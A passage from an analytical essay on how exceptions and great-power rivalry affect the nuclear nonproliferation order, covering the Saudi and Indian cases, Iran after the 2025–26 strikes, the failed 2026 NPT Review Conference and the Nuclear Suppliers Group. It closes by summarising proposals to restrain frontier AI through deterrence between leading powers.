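If the Emirates do ask, the Saudi terms may not be the reason. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage*, Saudi leaders have said since 2011, long before Washington offered them anything, that they would match Iran's capabilities. Iran attacked nearly every country in the region in 2026, and the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* predicts that many of those countries will conclude they need a deterrent. They might want enrichment regardless of what Washington agreed with Saudi Arabia. Competition between sellers could also loosen terms in several countries at once, even if no buyer copied another.

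Each explanation leads one to expect different evidence.

| | Precedent | Shared threat | Competition among suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When requests come | Soon after an exception, even if nothing else has changed | After an attack or an advance in a rival's programme | When another seller makes an offer |
| Who makes them | States with a similar legal position, or a clause like the Emirati one | The most exposed states, whatever their legal position | Buyers with several bidders |
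| What they ask for | The terms the other state received | Means of deterrence, or a firmer guarantee | Fewer conditions or better financing |

The Emirates could also find a Saudi enrichment plant alarming in itself. Ganapathy expects the Emirates and Turkey to react if Saudi Arabia uses its new route to enrich uranium. They would be responding more to a rival's capability than to American favouritism, though the American exception would still have contributed by opening that route. Keeping an exception secret or calling it unique might stop others from citing it, but it would not reassure a neighbour worried about the centrifuges.

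A single Emirati request for enrichment would be weak evidence that the Saudi precedent matters to the Emirates, because fear of Iran could also prompt it. To illustrate with invented numbers, an observer might start out 50% confident that the precedent matters, and put the chance of a request within five years at 60% if it does and 40% if it doesn't. A request would then raise that confidence only to 60%. If the danger from Iran had faded first, the two chances might be 40% and 10%, and the same request would raise the observer's confidence to 80%.

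Records of the negotiations would be better evidence than public complaints. They could show that Emirati officials had dropped the idea of enrichment and revived it after reading the Saudi terms, or that American officials wanted to refuse and decided they no longer could. A request for the Saudi wording from a state that faced little threat and had no rival supplier seeking its business would also be evidence of precedent. If the Emirates never invoke their minute, even after Saudi Arabia begins enriching uranium, the precedent will have been weaker than its critics feared.

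## Whether unequal treatment makes other members leave or cheat

Most NPT members will never receive an exception or seriously ask for one. They can still react to exceptions for others by leaving the treaty, secretly working on a bomb, or staying in and doing less to support it. Complaints alone do not show that unfairness changes what members do.

### Violations that follow violations

Members might break the rules because they see others break them. Kaplow tested this idea on NPT members from 1968 to 2010 in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*. In his theory, each government complies only while it expects enough others to comply. A safe country may not care if several others cheat, but one with dangerous neighbours and the skill to build a bomb may need almost everyone to comply, so news of a violation is likely to change its behaviour first.

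Kaplow measured the treaty's record by the three-year change in the number of members with weapons programmes, which ranged from −3 to 4. He then estimated how this trend was related to a member's chance of having a programme, using up to 5,662 observations, each covering one country in one year, and leaving out the five nuclear-weapon states. An increase of one in the trend was associated with roughly double the odds of having a programme. The relationship held after he controlled for wealth, nuclear assistance, recent wars, alliances and weapons programmes in rival states. Most members had such low odds that doubling them made little difference. For a high-risk member, the probability of a programme was about 25 percentage points higher when the treaty's record was slightly worsening than when it was slightly improving.

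Kaplow's count of violations seems, from his description, to include the member's own programme, so a state that starts work on a bomb would worsen the trend it is supposed to be reacting to. This also casts doubt on one of his checks, in which a worsening record affected members more than non-members, since only a member's programme enters the count. Kaplow avoided this problem in another check by counting only violations outside a state's own region, which excludes the state itself and its neighbours. The relationship remained statistically significant. That makes simple fear of a neighbour an unlikely explanation, though a common cause, such as the spread of nuclear technology in the 1970s, could still have prompted several programmes at once. The evidence also comes from few countries. Sixteen states had active programmes after 1968, and only nine of them belonged to the treaty at some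 point during that work.

Even if the relationship is causal, it is little evidence about the effect of favouritism. Kaplow's count omits the arsenals of India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, and the 2008 waiver did not change the count. He criticises Washington for tolerating Saudi Arabia's failure to conclude a safeguards agreement for about twenty years after it joined, but he does not count late agreements as violations. A test of favouritism would have to compare violations the enforcer tolerated with those it punished, to see whether the tolerated ones did more to encourage others, and nine countries are too few for that comparison.

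Kaplow's results suggest that members have to be able to see violations before they react to them. When fewer than about a quarter of members allowed full inspections, the trend made no significant difference to what others did. Kaplow reasons that governments learn little from a clean record if nobody could have detected cheating. An enforcer that knows of a violation might therefore do better to keep quiet.

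### Why an enforcer might hide a violation

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that the United States has done this. They describe two ways in which publicity can lead to further violations. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, a government learns that more states are cheating than it had thought, and concludes that it would suffer less disgrace for doing the same. In the threat mechanism, a government that learns of a rival's programme may want a bomb to defend itself.

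Their model has an enforcer, a possible violator A and another member B. A decides whether to break the rules, and only the enforcer sees what A does. The enforcer also knows how severely it can punish A. If it publicises a violation, A can return to compliance and escape punishment, or continue and be punished. If the enforcer hides the violation, B knows only that nobody has announced one. B then decides whether to break the rules too.

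To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose B gains 4 for every state that complies, 2 from having its own bomb, and another 3 from having one if A is armed.

| | A complies | A arms |
|---|---|---|
| B's payoff if it complies | 8 | 4 |
| B's payoff if it arms | 6 | 5 |

B prefers to comply if A does, but it will arm if it knows A has violated, because arming is then worth 5 to B and complying only 4. If B only suspects a violation and gives it probability k, complying is worth 8 − 4k and arming is worth 6 − k. B therefore complies as long as k is below two thirds, so it may comply even when it thinks A has probably violated.

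Suppose state A has broken the rules, and state B will arm if it learns that A is staying armed. The enforcer gains 5 for each state that complies and loses 1 if it hides A's violation. If A would give in to pressure, the enforcer should publicise the violation, because both states will then comply and it will get 10. If A would not give in, publicising the violation leads B to arm as well and the enforcer gets nothing, whereas hiding it keeps B in compliance and the enforcer gets 4. The enforcer should therefore hide a violation only when it cannot reverse the violation and another state would otherwise follow.

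The mathematics supports the threat mechanism better than the pessimism mechanism. Carnegie and Carson note in their appendix that they assume each complying state adds the same amount to B's payoff, which means the general rate of cheating cannot affect B's willingness to comply. In the example, B copies A only because it gets an extra 3 from matching an armed A. Without that 3, B would comply whatever A did. Evidence for the pessimism mechanism therefore has to come from history. This matters for the dispute over favouritism because a distant country that resents an exception without being threatened by it could react only through pessimism.

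Carnegie and Carson conclude from declassified American documents that Washington concealed what it knew about the nuclear programmes of Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. They also conclude that it thought each programme was irreversible and likely to prompt others. By 1969, American officials had judged that Israel had a weapon. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or eventually their own bombs, and that countries farther away would be less willing to join the new nonproliferation treaty. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

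When either condition was missing, Washington let the information out. It expected Brazil to resist pressure but saw little risk that others would follow, so it did not hide Brazil's programme. It thought South Korea would back down, so officials quietly warned nuclear suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers.

To outsiders, Washington's silence about the Israeli and Pakistani nuclear programmes looks like a favour to friends. Carnegie and Carson reply that Washington also hid the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies, and exposed that of South Korea, which was. This is a fair answer to the claim that alliance alone decided which programmes Washington hid, but it is less persuasive against a looser charge of favouritism, because whether a programme is irreversible depends partly on how hard the enforcer is willing to push. Kissinger wrote that the United States could not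 control Israel's programme and "may not want to try to". If Washington goes easy on a useful state, that state's bomb soon becomes irreversible, and concealing it then becomes the sensible way to protect the treaty. The same silence can therefore come first from favouritism and later from concern for the regime.

Concealment has a drawback even when it works. If the enforcer always published what it knew, B could take silence as a sign that the enforcer had found no violation. Once B realises that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, it can no longer rely on silence. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance of a hidden violation. With the payoffs above, it still complies. But if B comes to value each complying state at 3 instead of 4, it will comply only while that chance is below one third, so at 40% it arms, possibly against a programme that does not exist. The enforcer cannot prevent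 this by promising full disclosure, because everyone can foresee that it will want to break the promise when the next irreversible programme appears.

Carnegie and Carson suggest that worries of this kind may have contributed to the decision to widen the IAEA's powers after 1990, because many governments take part in the agency's work and it can hide less than a single state can. They consider this plausible but do not test it. The exposure of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 would have been enough to explain the decision.

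### Iran after the attacks

Iran shows what can happen when an inspected member comes to see the enforcers as attackers. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade.

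A second war began on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, says nuclear facilities came under fire again in that war. Reuters reported in November that there had been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Both reports can be true if the later attacks on those sites were small.

In June 2026 Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, announced that inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran did not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for noncompliance, in a resolution drafted by Britain, France, Germany and the United States. It was the first such referral in twenty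 years, and many saw it as symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

By 19 November talks were deadlocked, and in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that holding Iran responsible blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). On 7 December the head of Iran's nuclear organisation said that Iran had no IAEA inspectors and that the Supreme Leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

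Iranian politicians have debated leaving the treaty. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)). In November a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand" and questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that the debate extends beyond parliament to Iranian society and its centres of power. On 23 November the head of parliament's security committee said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the authorities, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО,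 заявил депутат* (2026). As of early December Iran was still a member.

Iran's complaint about unequal treatment seems strong. Iran joined the treaty and accepted inspections. Its inspected plants were then bombed by the United States and Israel, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty. Defenders of the pressure on Iran can answer that Iran broke a promise Israel never made, but that doesn't reassure other governments that worry about how much protection membership gives them.

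It is much less clear that Israel's exemption caused Iran to shut inspectors out or to consider leaving. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, a few months after Nixon and Meir reached their understanding on Israel's weapons, and stayed in for more than half a century while the exemption continued. Because the exemption hardly changed in that time, it cannot by itself explain a change in 2025. The bombing can, and so can the reasons Iran gives for refusing inspections. In a statement to IAEA members, Iran cited the threat of new attacks and an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. It also pointed out that the United States sits on the agency's board and would learn what inspectors found, with no guarantee that it wouldn't use the findings to choose targets. An Iranian government could have all these fears even if Israel had no nuclear weapons.

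Iran's talk of withdrawal may also be bargaining. The leadership can threaten to let the withdrawal bill proceed, but it would lose that threat by carrying it out. Iran can also keep its options open without leaving the treaty, since inspectors cannot check its uranium even though it is still a member.

Iran is also reacting as a state under punishment. The argument that favouritism weakens the order depends more on how the states that are only watching react, and they had a chance to do so in New York.

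### The 2026 Review Conference

Diplomats from 130 states met there from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty but, as in 2015 and 2022, failed to agree on a final document. The most obvious obstacle was a sentence in the last draft stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this and also objected that the drafters had dropped a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

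The treaty already bars Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, but this sentence named only Iran, and "can never" leaves no room for the right to withdraw. The paragraph containing it, quoted in Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, also expressed serious concern about "unresolved non-compliance" with safeguards. Iran was therefore being asked to endorse a finding against itself in a text that no longer mentioned the bombing. Some of the pressure came from outside Washington, as many other governments, including Western ones, wanted the document to refer to the board's finding.

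The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, could have put the draft forward and made the objectors block it openly. Instead, he announced that there was no agreement, so they did not have to.

The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove commitments to disarm from successive drafts, even though they disagreed about much else. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, for example, and China accused the United States of exaggerating threats to justify its spending. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the five "methodically forced" out any passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft included only a call for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. An earlier draft had required the five to present national reports in open, interactive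 sessions in every review cycle. The final draft limited this to one cycle and a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy thinks probably meant excluding outside organisations.

As in the collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe, rivals cooperated at everyone else's expense, but here they were protecting their own privilege rather than preventing a new arsenal. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) predicts that many non-nuclear states will conclude that the five nuclear powers now care about the treaty only as a way to keep others from getting the bomb. Afterwards, Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa jointly complained that the nuclear powers had been less flexible than the states without nuclear weapons.

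The failed conferences are still poor evidence that ordinary members are withdrawing their consent, because ordinary members did not cause the failures. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked it over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops occupied. In 2026 the main quarrel was between the United States and Iran, and when Viet asked for at least a procedural agreement on improving future reviews, Russia, China and Iran refused that too. Favouritism had little to do with the 2022 failure, but it played a part in 2026 and in 2015, when the proposed zone would have required Israel to disarm.

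Chatham House recalls that the 1985 conference did reach consensus, because Washington and Moscow set their quarrels aside to get it. Members agreed even though Israel, a state outside the treaty, had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq in 1981 and the superpowers' arsenals were near their Cold War peak. The great powers' willingness to cooperate seems to have mattered more than the attack, although the attacks of 2025 were much larger and the United States took part in them. Iraq stayed in the treaty after 1981 while it worked secretly on a bomb, so the consensus did not mean that every member was complying.

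### Grievances and what members do about them

If unequal treatment were driving members away, one might expect their positions to move steadily apart from those of the nuclear powers. Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, looked for such a movement in the statements that governments make at review conferences. They used Wordfish, a statistical method that researchers often apply to party manifestos. It assumes that the expected number of times word *j* appears in statement *i*, written λ, follows

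log λ = α + ψ + βθ.

Here α adjusts for the length of the statement and ψ for how common the word is. θ is the statement's position on the scale, and β measures how strongly the word separates one end of the scale from the other. If some governments consistently use different words from others, the method places them far apart, and nobody has to classify the words beforehand. Barnum and Lo interpret the scale as running from an emphasis on nonproliferation to one on disarmament. They found little evidence that nuclear and non-nuclear states were moving apart on it.

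The study's finding counts against the claim that the treaty is unravelling because the two groups want increasingly different things. It leaves open whether favouritism is doing harm, because a complaint about Israel or India may use the same vocabulary as a general call for disarmament, and one group can lose patience even if the two stay equally far apart for decades. The study also predates the failures of 2022 and 2026.

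A government that has lost interest in the treaty may send fewer people to its conferences. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* notes that delegations were smaller than usual and that only four had a minister deliver the opening statement. It describes a gradual disengagement. Elbahtimy, who followed the last day closely, saw widespread indifference to the weakened draft among the treaty's traditional supporters. These are signs of weaker commitment, but low expectations of the conference would produce them too. Members still held firm when they cared about an issue. Most defended the ban on nuclear tests, and the American delegation failed to get language supporting it removed from the draft.

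Flatoff and Kimball report that governments affirmed their general support for the NPT throughout the conference. The states that joined the separate treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons have also stayed in the NPT. Continued membership is weak evidence of satisfaction, since leaving would alarm neighbours and invite sanctions, but it does show that resentment has not so far outweighed those dangers.

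Japan's conduct in the 1970s suggests that threats should not be taken at face value. According to Kaplow, Japanese officials told the Americans that further nuclear tests by India or others might lead Japan to seek its own deterrent. India tested in 1974, and two years later Japan ratified the NPT, having decided that it was better off under American protection. The officials may have been sincere, but their concern did not determine what Japan did, and voicing it may have helped to secure that protection.

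Egypt comes closer to being a case where an exception changed a member's behaviour. It refuses to adopt the additional protocol and has long said this is because Israel remains outside the NPT. The refusal fits the grievance, since Egypt is declining further inspection while its neighbour's weapons work gets none. Gibbons found that American persuasion failed to change Egypt's mind. But Egypt may value the refusal as leverage over Israel, or may dislike intrusive inspections for other reasons. The test would be whether Egypt adopted the protocol after Israel accepted full inspection, which no Israeli government has done.

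## Clubs, universal treaties and the decline of the enforcers

Egypt can complain about Israel's exemption at every NPT conference and can block any final document. It had no say in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), to which it does not belong, wrote an exception for India. A club can ignore outsiders' objections, but it can't make outsiders obey its rules, and they may find another seller. The nuclear order relies on both a universal treaty and a club, and both work less well when the great powers compete.

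### Why the order has both

Exporters began to form clubs because the NPT left gaps. Article III requires safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing nuclear material, but it doesn't list that equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting governments formed the Zangger Committee to draw up a list. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), they exchanged notes instead of negotiating another treaty, and each government declared in its notes that it would apply the list through its own export laws.

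Speaking on behalf of the NSG's chair, Tropepi (2026) explained in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that Article III also leaves out technology, such as reactor designs, and dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The NSG covers both, having added dual-use goods in 1992, a year after Iraq's secret programme was exposed. Adding them to the NPT would have required an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states could have blocked. The club could also include France, a major exporter that did not join the NPT until 1992.

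The NSG depends on the treaty in turn. The group has no inspectors, secretariat or budget. Its central condition is that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, which is practical because nearly every state has already done so under the NPT. This division of labour resembles the mix of a general treaty and separate deals that Verdier recommends.

A club also has more discretion. Under a principle the NSG adopted in 1994, a supplier should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the sale won't contribute to proliferation, even when the buyer belongs to the NPT. Suppliers can therefore refuse a government they suspect without first proving a violation. The same discretion makes it easier to favour a friendly government, because a supplier can say it trusts one buyer more than another.

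| | NPT | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | Every party, by law | Participants only, by political commitment |
| Who must agree to a written exception | A majority of parties, including the five and the parties on the IAEA's board | All 48 participants |
| What others can see | The treaty text and open conference debates | The published decision, but not the discussions behind it |
| What a dissatisfied outsider or member can do | Block a conference document, refuse extra inspections or withdraw | Buy from a seller outside the group |

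No government has amended the NPT to favour a friend, so exceptions to the wider order have been either tacit, like American acceptance of Israel's arsenal, or decided by the club. An exception written into the treaty would be the most visible kind, which is one reason governments look for other ways to make them.

### What the consensus rule does to exceptions

Gheorghe describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule as a veto over individual sales, with which any one participant can block a transfer. But the group itself says that each government decides on its own export licences and that it takes no collective decisions on them. Participants do tell one another when they refuse to license a dual-use export, and they are supposed to consult the government that refused before approving the same sale.

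If the group's own account is right, participants can veto changes to the rules but can't use the veto to stop a government from breaking them. A government that wants a written exception for a friend has to persuade every other participant, but it can sell to the friend without permission under a convenient reading of the rules, then block any collective response. China sold reactors to Pakistan at Chashma in this way. The consensus rule therefore discourages formal exceptions more than informal ones.

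India needed a formal exception because the US Congress had made the India-US nuclear deal conditional on the NSG's approval (The Japan Times, *Japan say no to India-U.S. nuclear deal*, 2007). Washington and New Delhi had hoped for a decision in April 2007, but it came in September 2008.

Unanimity gets harder to reach as a club grows. The NSG started with seven governments and now has 48. If each had an independent 98% chance of accepting a proposal, all seven would accept it 87% of the time, but all 48 would accept it only 38% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so an applicant's sponsors may matter more than the number of participants. Pakistan had no coalition like the one that pressed India's case in 2008.

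The rule also makes exceptions hard to repeal. Ending India's waiver would require the consent of the governments that wanted it. Those governments agreed to narrow the waiver in 2011, but they could have refused.

New participants also need unanimous approval. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says India's and Pakistan's applications failed because neither country has joined the NPT. Gheorghe emphasises rivalry, since the United States and Russia support India while China favours Pakistan. Both explanations may be right, because India's absence from the NPT gives China a respectable reason to block a rival. If India joined first, it could veto Pakistan.

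Leaving capable exporters outside the group is also risky. The European Leadership Network (2023) notes that many non-participants could supply items useful to a weapons programme, but that admitting them would make consensus harder. They can promise to follow the guidelines without joining. If an outsider does not restrict its exports, sensitive technology can spread, as Pakistan's enrichment technology did to North Korea and Iran.

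### Rival patrons

Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller (2019) examine how competition between great powers affects nuclear rules in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*. They treat the United States and the Soviet Union as heads of two hierarchies, each trying to keep its followers and attract new ones. They identify three ways one hierarchy can change how the other works.

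The first is competitive shaming, in which a great power criticises its rival to make it a less attractive leader. Colgan and Miller argue that Soviet shaming led Washington to launch Atoms for Peace in 1953. Moscow then tried to outbid Washington with its own sharing programme. When nuclear sharing began to threaten both powers' dominance over weaker states, they cooperated and helped create the IAEA.

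Shaming and outbidding by rivals seem likely to damage different parts of the present order. Publicising American favouritism gives NPT members a reason to doubt that the treaty is fair, while offering reactors on easier terms takes customers away from the exporters' club. Competition can also create exceptions, as when the Trump administration defended its Saudi agreement partly by citing the danger of outbidding.

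### A buyer's market

Gheorghe gives a different explanation for the start of nuclear sharing. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could already build nuclear facilities in the early 1950s and had few qualms about selling. Gheorghe argues that Washington and Moscow failed to stop them, so they became suppliers themselves to influence what other countries bought.

In her theory, some buyers want a bomb, while others, called "hedgers", want an enrichment or reprocessing plant so they could make one at short notice. The great powers can stop both kinds of buyer from playing suppliers off against one another by organising the suppliers into a cartel whose members all insist on the same terms.

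India was good at this kind of bargaining. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy commission, visited Moscow while the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would not confirm or deny reaching an agreement there, and later told the Americans about the advantages of Soviet help. India also got Britain and France to compete. France had offered to help build a reactor over five years under French authority, but Britain gave India the design for a better one and more control over it. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 test using the Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology.

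South Korea tried something similar in the 1970s and failed. The United States got France to agree to withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea gave up the plant. South Korea began to back down in January 1976, mostly because the United States had already put pressure on these two suppliers. Gheorghe credits the new suppliers' cartel, but the NSG adopted its first guidelines only that same month.

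The NSG seldom met in the years that followed, which also fits her account of a strong cartel imperfectly. In 1978 a French company sold Romania equipment for extracting plutonium, offering a lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor, even though France was one of the club's founders. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026), a study of French, Canadian and West German exports to Asia in the 1970s, looks instead at what each government believed its nuclear history and capabilities entitled it to do. If such beliefs matter, the number of great powers can't fully explain how suppliers behave.

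Gheorghe predicted in 2019 that a world with several rival great powers would make the NSG less effective and probably bring a sharp rise in proliferation, but no new state has built a bomb since North Korea. The more cautious part of her forecast has held up better. Saudi Arabia has used competition among suppliers to seek enrichment, as she expected, and the dispute over India's membership has continued. Yet the NSG's participants agreed on changes to their control lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while Russia was at war in Ukraine. In 2024 they also reviewed their rules on enrichment exports and left them unchanged. Rivals can apparently still agree on technical lists, where no friendly state's status is at stake.

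### The argument that American inhibition is losing force

In *The End of Inhibition*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) accept Gavin's account of inhibition but argue that the policy is becoming less effective because of declining American power, political polarisation at home and reduced legitimacy abroad.

Their figures show a modest American decline relative to the world and a steep one relative to China.

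| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world capability for conventional war, 1989 | 15% | 11% |
| The same, 2016 | 13% | 23% |
| Share of world output, adjusted for prices, 1990 | 20% | 3.2% |
| The same, 2021 | 16% | 19% |

The first measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, includes population and steel production, so it overstates China's power and is a poor guide to how much pressure either country could put on a particular government. The nuclear trade is a better guide. Of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun between 2000 and the early 2020s, American companies supplied four, while Russian and Chinese companies supplied nineteen. The United States and the Soviet Union had dominated the trade during the Cold War.

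Polarisation makes American promises less believable, because a government that gives up a nuclear option needs the promise to last beyond the next election. The Senate approved the 1963 test ban treaty with 80 votes and the 2010 New START treaty with 71. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement that the Obama administration had negotiated with Iran. Iranian negotiators later wanted compensation if another president did the same.

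On legitimacy, Anderson and colleagues cite the invasion of Iraq, abandoned arms control agreements, and polls from 2020 showing record low opinions of the United States in many countries. A less popular America finds it harder to persuade other governments and to hold a coalition together. Public opinion measures this influence only indirectly, however, because a government may dislike an American president and still enforce export controls for its own reasons.

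Their main example from the reactor trade is Vietnam. In the 2014 nuclear cooperation agreement, Washington settled for a non-binding statement that Vietnam intended to forgo enrichment. Anderson and colleagues say it had to, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. Competition can't be the whole explanation, since Saudi Arabia and Jordan could also turn to other sellers, yet Washington still demanded a binding promise from them. Vietnam cancelled the planned Russian and Japanese plants in 2016 and revived its nuclear power programme in 2024.

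Events since 2023 have supported part of the argument. Anderson and colleagues expected Washington to "pay more" for allies' restraint, and cited its 2023 promise to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear matters. In 2025 Washington conceded much more to South Korea, though it got a promise of investment in return. The Saudi agreement, unlike the Vietnamese one, set out a possible route to enrichment.

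Iran fits less well. Anderson and colleagues thought American military threats against Iran had become less credible because it could retaliate, but the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. The United States could evidently still destroy Iranian plants, but this did not make Iran accept inspectors afterwards.

Anderson and colleagues do not predict a wave of new nuclear states. They also think America's influence over the world's financial networks may outlast its other advantages, though they see limits there too. By 2022 Iran was selling more oil to China than it had in 2017, before Washington reimposed sanctions.

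### What Russia and China still want

A weaker United States would matter less if its rivals helped to enforce the rules. In the Quincy Institute brief of January 2026, Ariel Petrovics argues that Russia and China still have strong reasons to do so. The most likely new nuclear states include American allies close to their borders, such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and Poland. The NPT also preserves their rank as recognised nuclear powers. Petrovics adds that great powers have often cooperated on nuclear matters even when relations were hostile.

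Petrovics's own evidence shows why this shared interest may not be enough. Russia needs North Korean and Iranian weapons for its war in Ukraine and no longer supports pressure on either supplier. Since 2018, China has called for relief from sanctions on North Korea, and since 2020 it has more than doubled its oil imports from Iran. A government can want few nuclear states and still protect a particular one, especially if it expects others to do the work of preventing the next.

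Later events fit this mixed pattern. Petrovics urged Washington to accept Russia's offer of a one-year extension to New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, but the treaty lapsed in February 2026. In April, AFP's *G7 'concerned' at Russian, Chinese nuclear build-up* (2026) reported a warning from seven Western and allied governments about the Russian and Chinese arsenals. At the 2026 Review Conference, the five recognised nuclear powers still cooperated to protect their own position, but not to pressure Iran.

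The shared interest therefore seems to protect the five powers' privileges and routine export controls better than it supports punishing any power's partner. The restraint of the United States is in doubt along with that of Russia and China, since it negotiated terms for a possible Saudi enrichment plant.

### Lost power or too many exceptions

If buyers start to refuse American conditions, the reason may be that Washington has lost leverage or that its exceptions have made the conditions harder to accept. Both can lead to the same refusal. A simple model separates them. Let V be the value to a buyer of an American reactor deal, k what the buyer gives up by renouncing enrichment, and R the value of the best offer from another seller. The buyer accepts the American terms if

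V − k ≥ R.

American decline raises R because other sellers can offer more. An exception for a neighbour raises k because renunciation would then leave the buyer behind the neighbour or look like an insult at home. Suppose V is 10 and the exception raises k from 6 to 8.

| Best rival offer | Before the neighbour's exception | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepts, with 4 left | Accepts, with 2 left |
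| 3 | Accepts, with 4 left | Refuses, since only 2 is left |
| 7 | Refuses | Refuses |

The exception changes the buyer's decision only in the middle row. If there is no rival seller, the exception causes resentment but the buyer does not refuse, and if there is a strong rival, the buyer refuses with or without the exception. An exception that did little harm while the United States was dominant could therefore do more harm later, even if other governments resent it no more than before.

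The history so far better supports lost power as the main cause. After India received its waiver in 2008, when the United States was still much stronger than its rivals, Pakistan and Israel failed to get the same treatment and the suppliers tightened their enrichment rules. Vietnam got easier terms even though no neighbour had received a similar exception. Anderson and colleagues do not include the waiver for India among the things that damaged American legitimacy. Lost power also leads to some exceptions, possibly including the Saudi agreement, so the two causes are hard to separate by date alone.

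States that need little from Washington would provide better evidence. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, for example, resisted the waiver for India and are not looking for American reactors. If they reduced their support for inspections and export controls after an exception was made, lost American leverage could hardly explain it. Congress could also provide a test by requiring Saudi Arabia to adopt the additional protocol as a condition of American exports. That would remove much of the exception while leaving the balance of power and the number of rival sellers unchanged. If other buyers then became more willing to accept strict terms, the exception itself had been doing harm.

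## Plans for restraining frontier AI through leading powers or clubs

No treaty limits frontier AI, but the United States already decides who can buy the specialised chips used to train and run it, much as nuclear exporters decide who can buy reactors. The best of these chips depend on American designs and tools. Some researchers want leading governments to go much further and stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task.

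### Sabotage between rivals, denial to rogues

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) borrows most directly from the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want the leading powers to deter one another from seeking superintelligence and to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states.

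They call the deterrence part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state close to superintelligence loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may learn to find its rivals' missile submarines or shut down their power grids, and then dictate terms. Either way, its rivals have a reason to stop the project before it is finished. They could secretly degrade its training runs, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A government that expects this will not make an open bid for dominance.

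Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to sabotage. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments tell one another how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent.

Under MAIM, each power decides for itself which projects it will not tolerate, and only states able to carry out an attack have any say. MAIM would stop a rival from acquiring something, so it is closer to Israel's strikes on Iraqi and Syrian reactors than to its namesake, mutual assured destruction, which deters the use of weapons both sides already have. Preventive strikes of this kind have been rare. The United States considered one against China's weapons programme but never carried it out.

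*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race to build artificial general intelligence, but warns that MAIM could lead to war. If developers protect their projects well enough against hacking and covert sabotage, a rival will be able to threaten them only with missiles. The rival might then have to choose between accepting the project and striking the territory of a nuclear-armed state.

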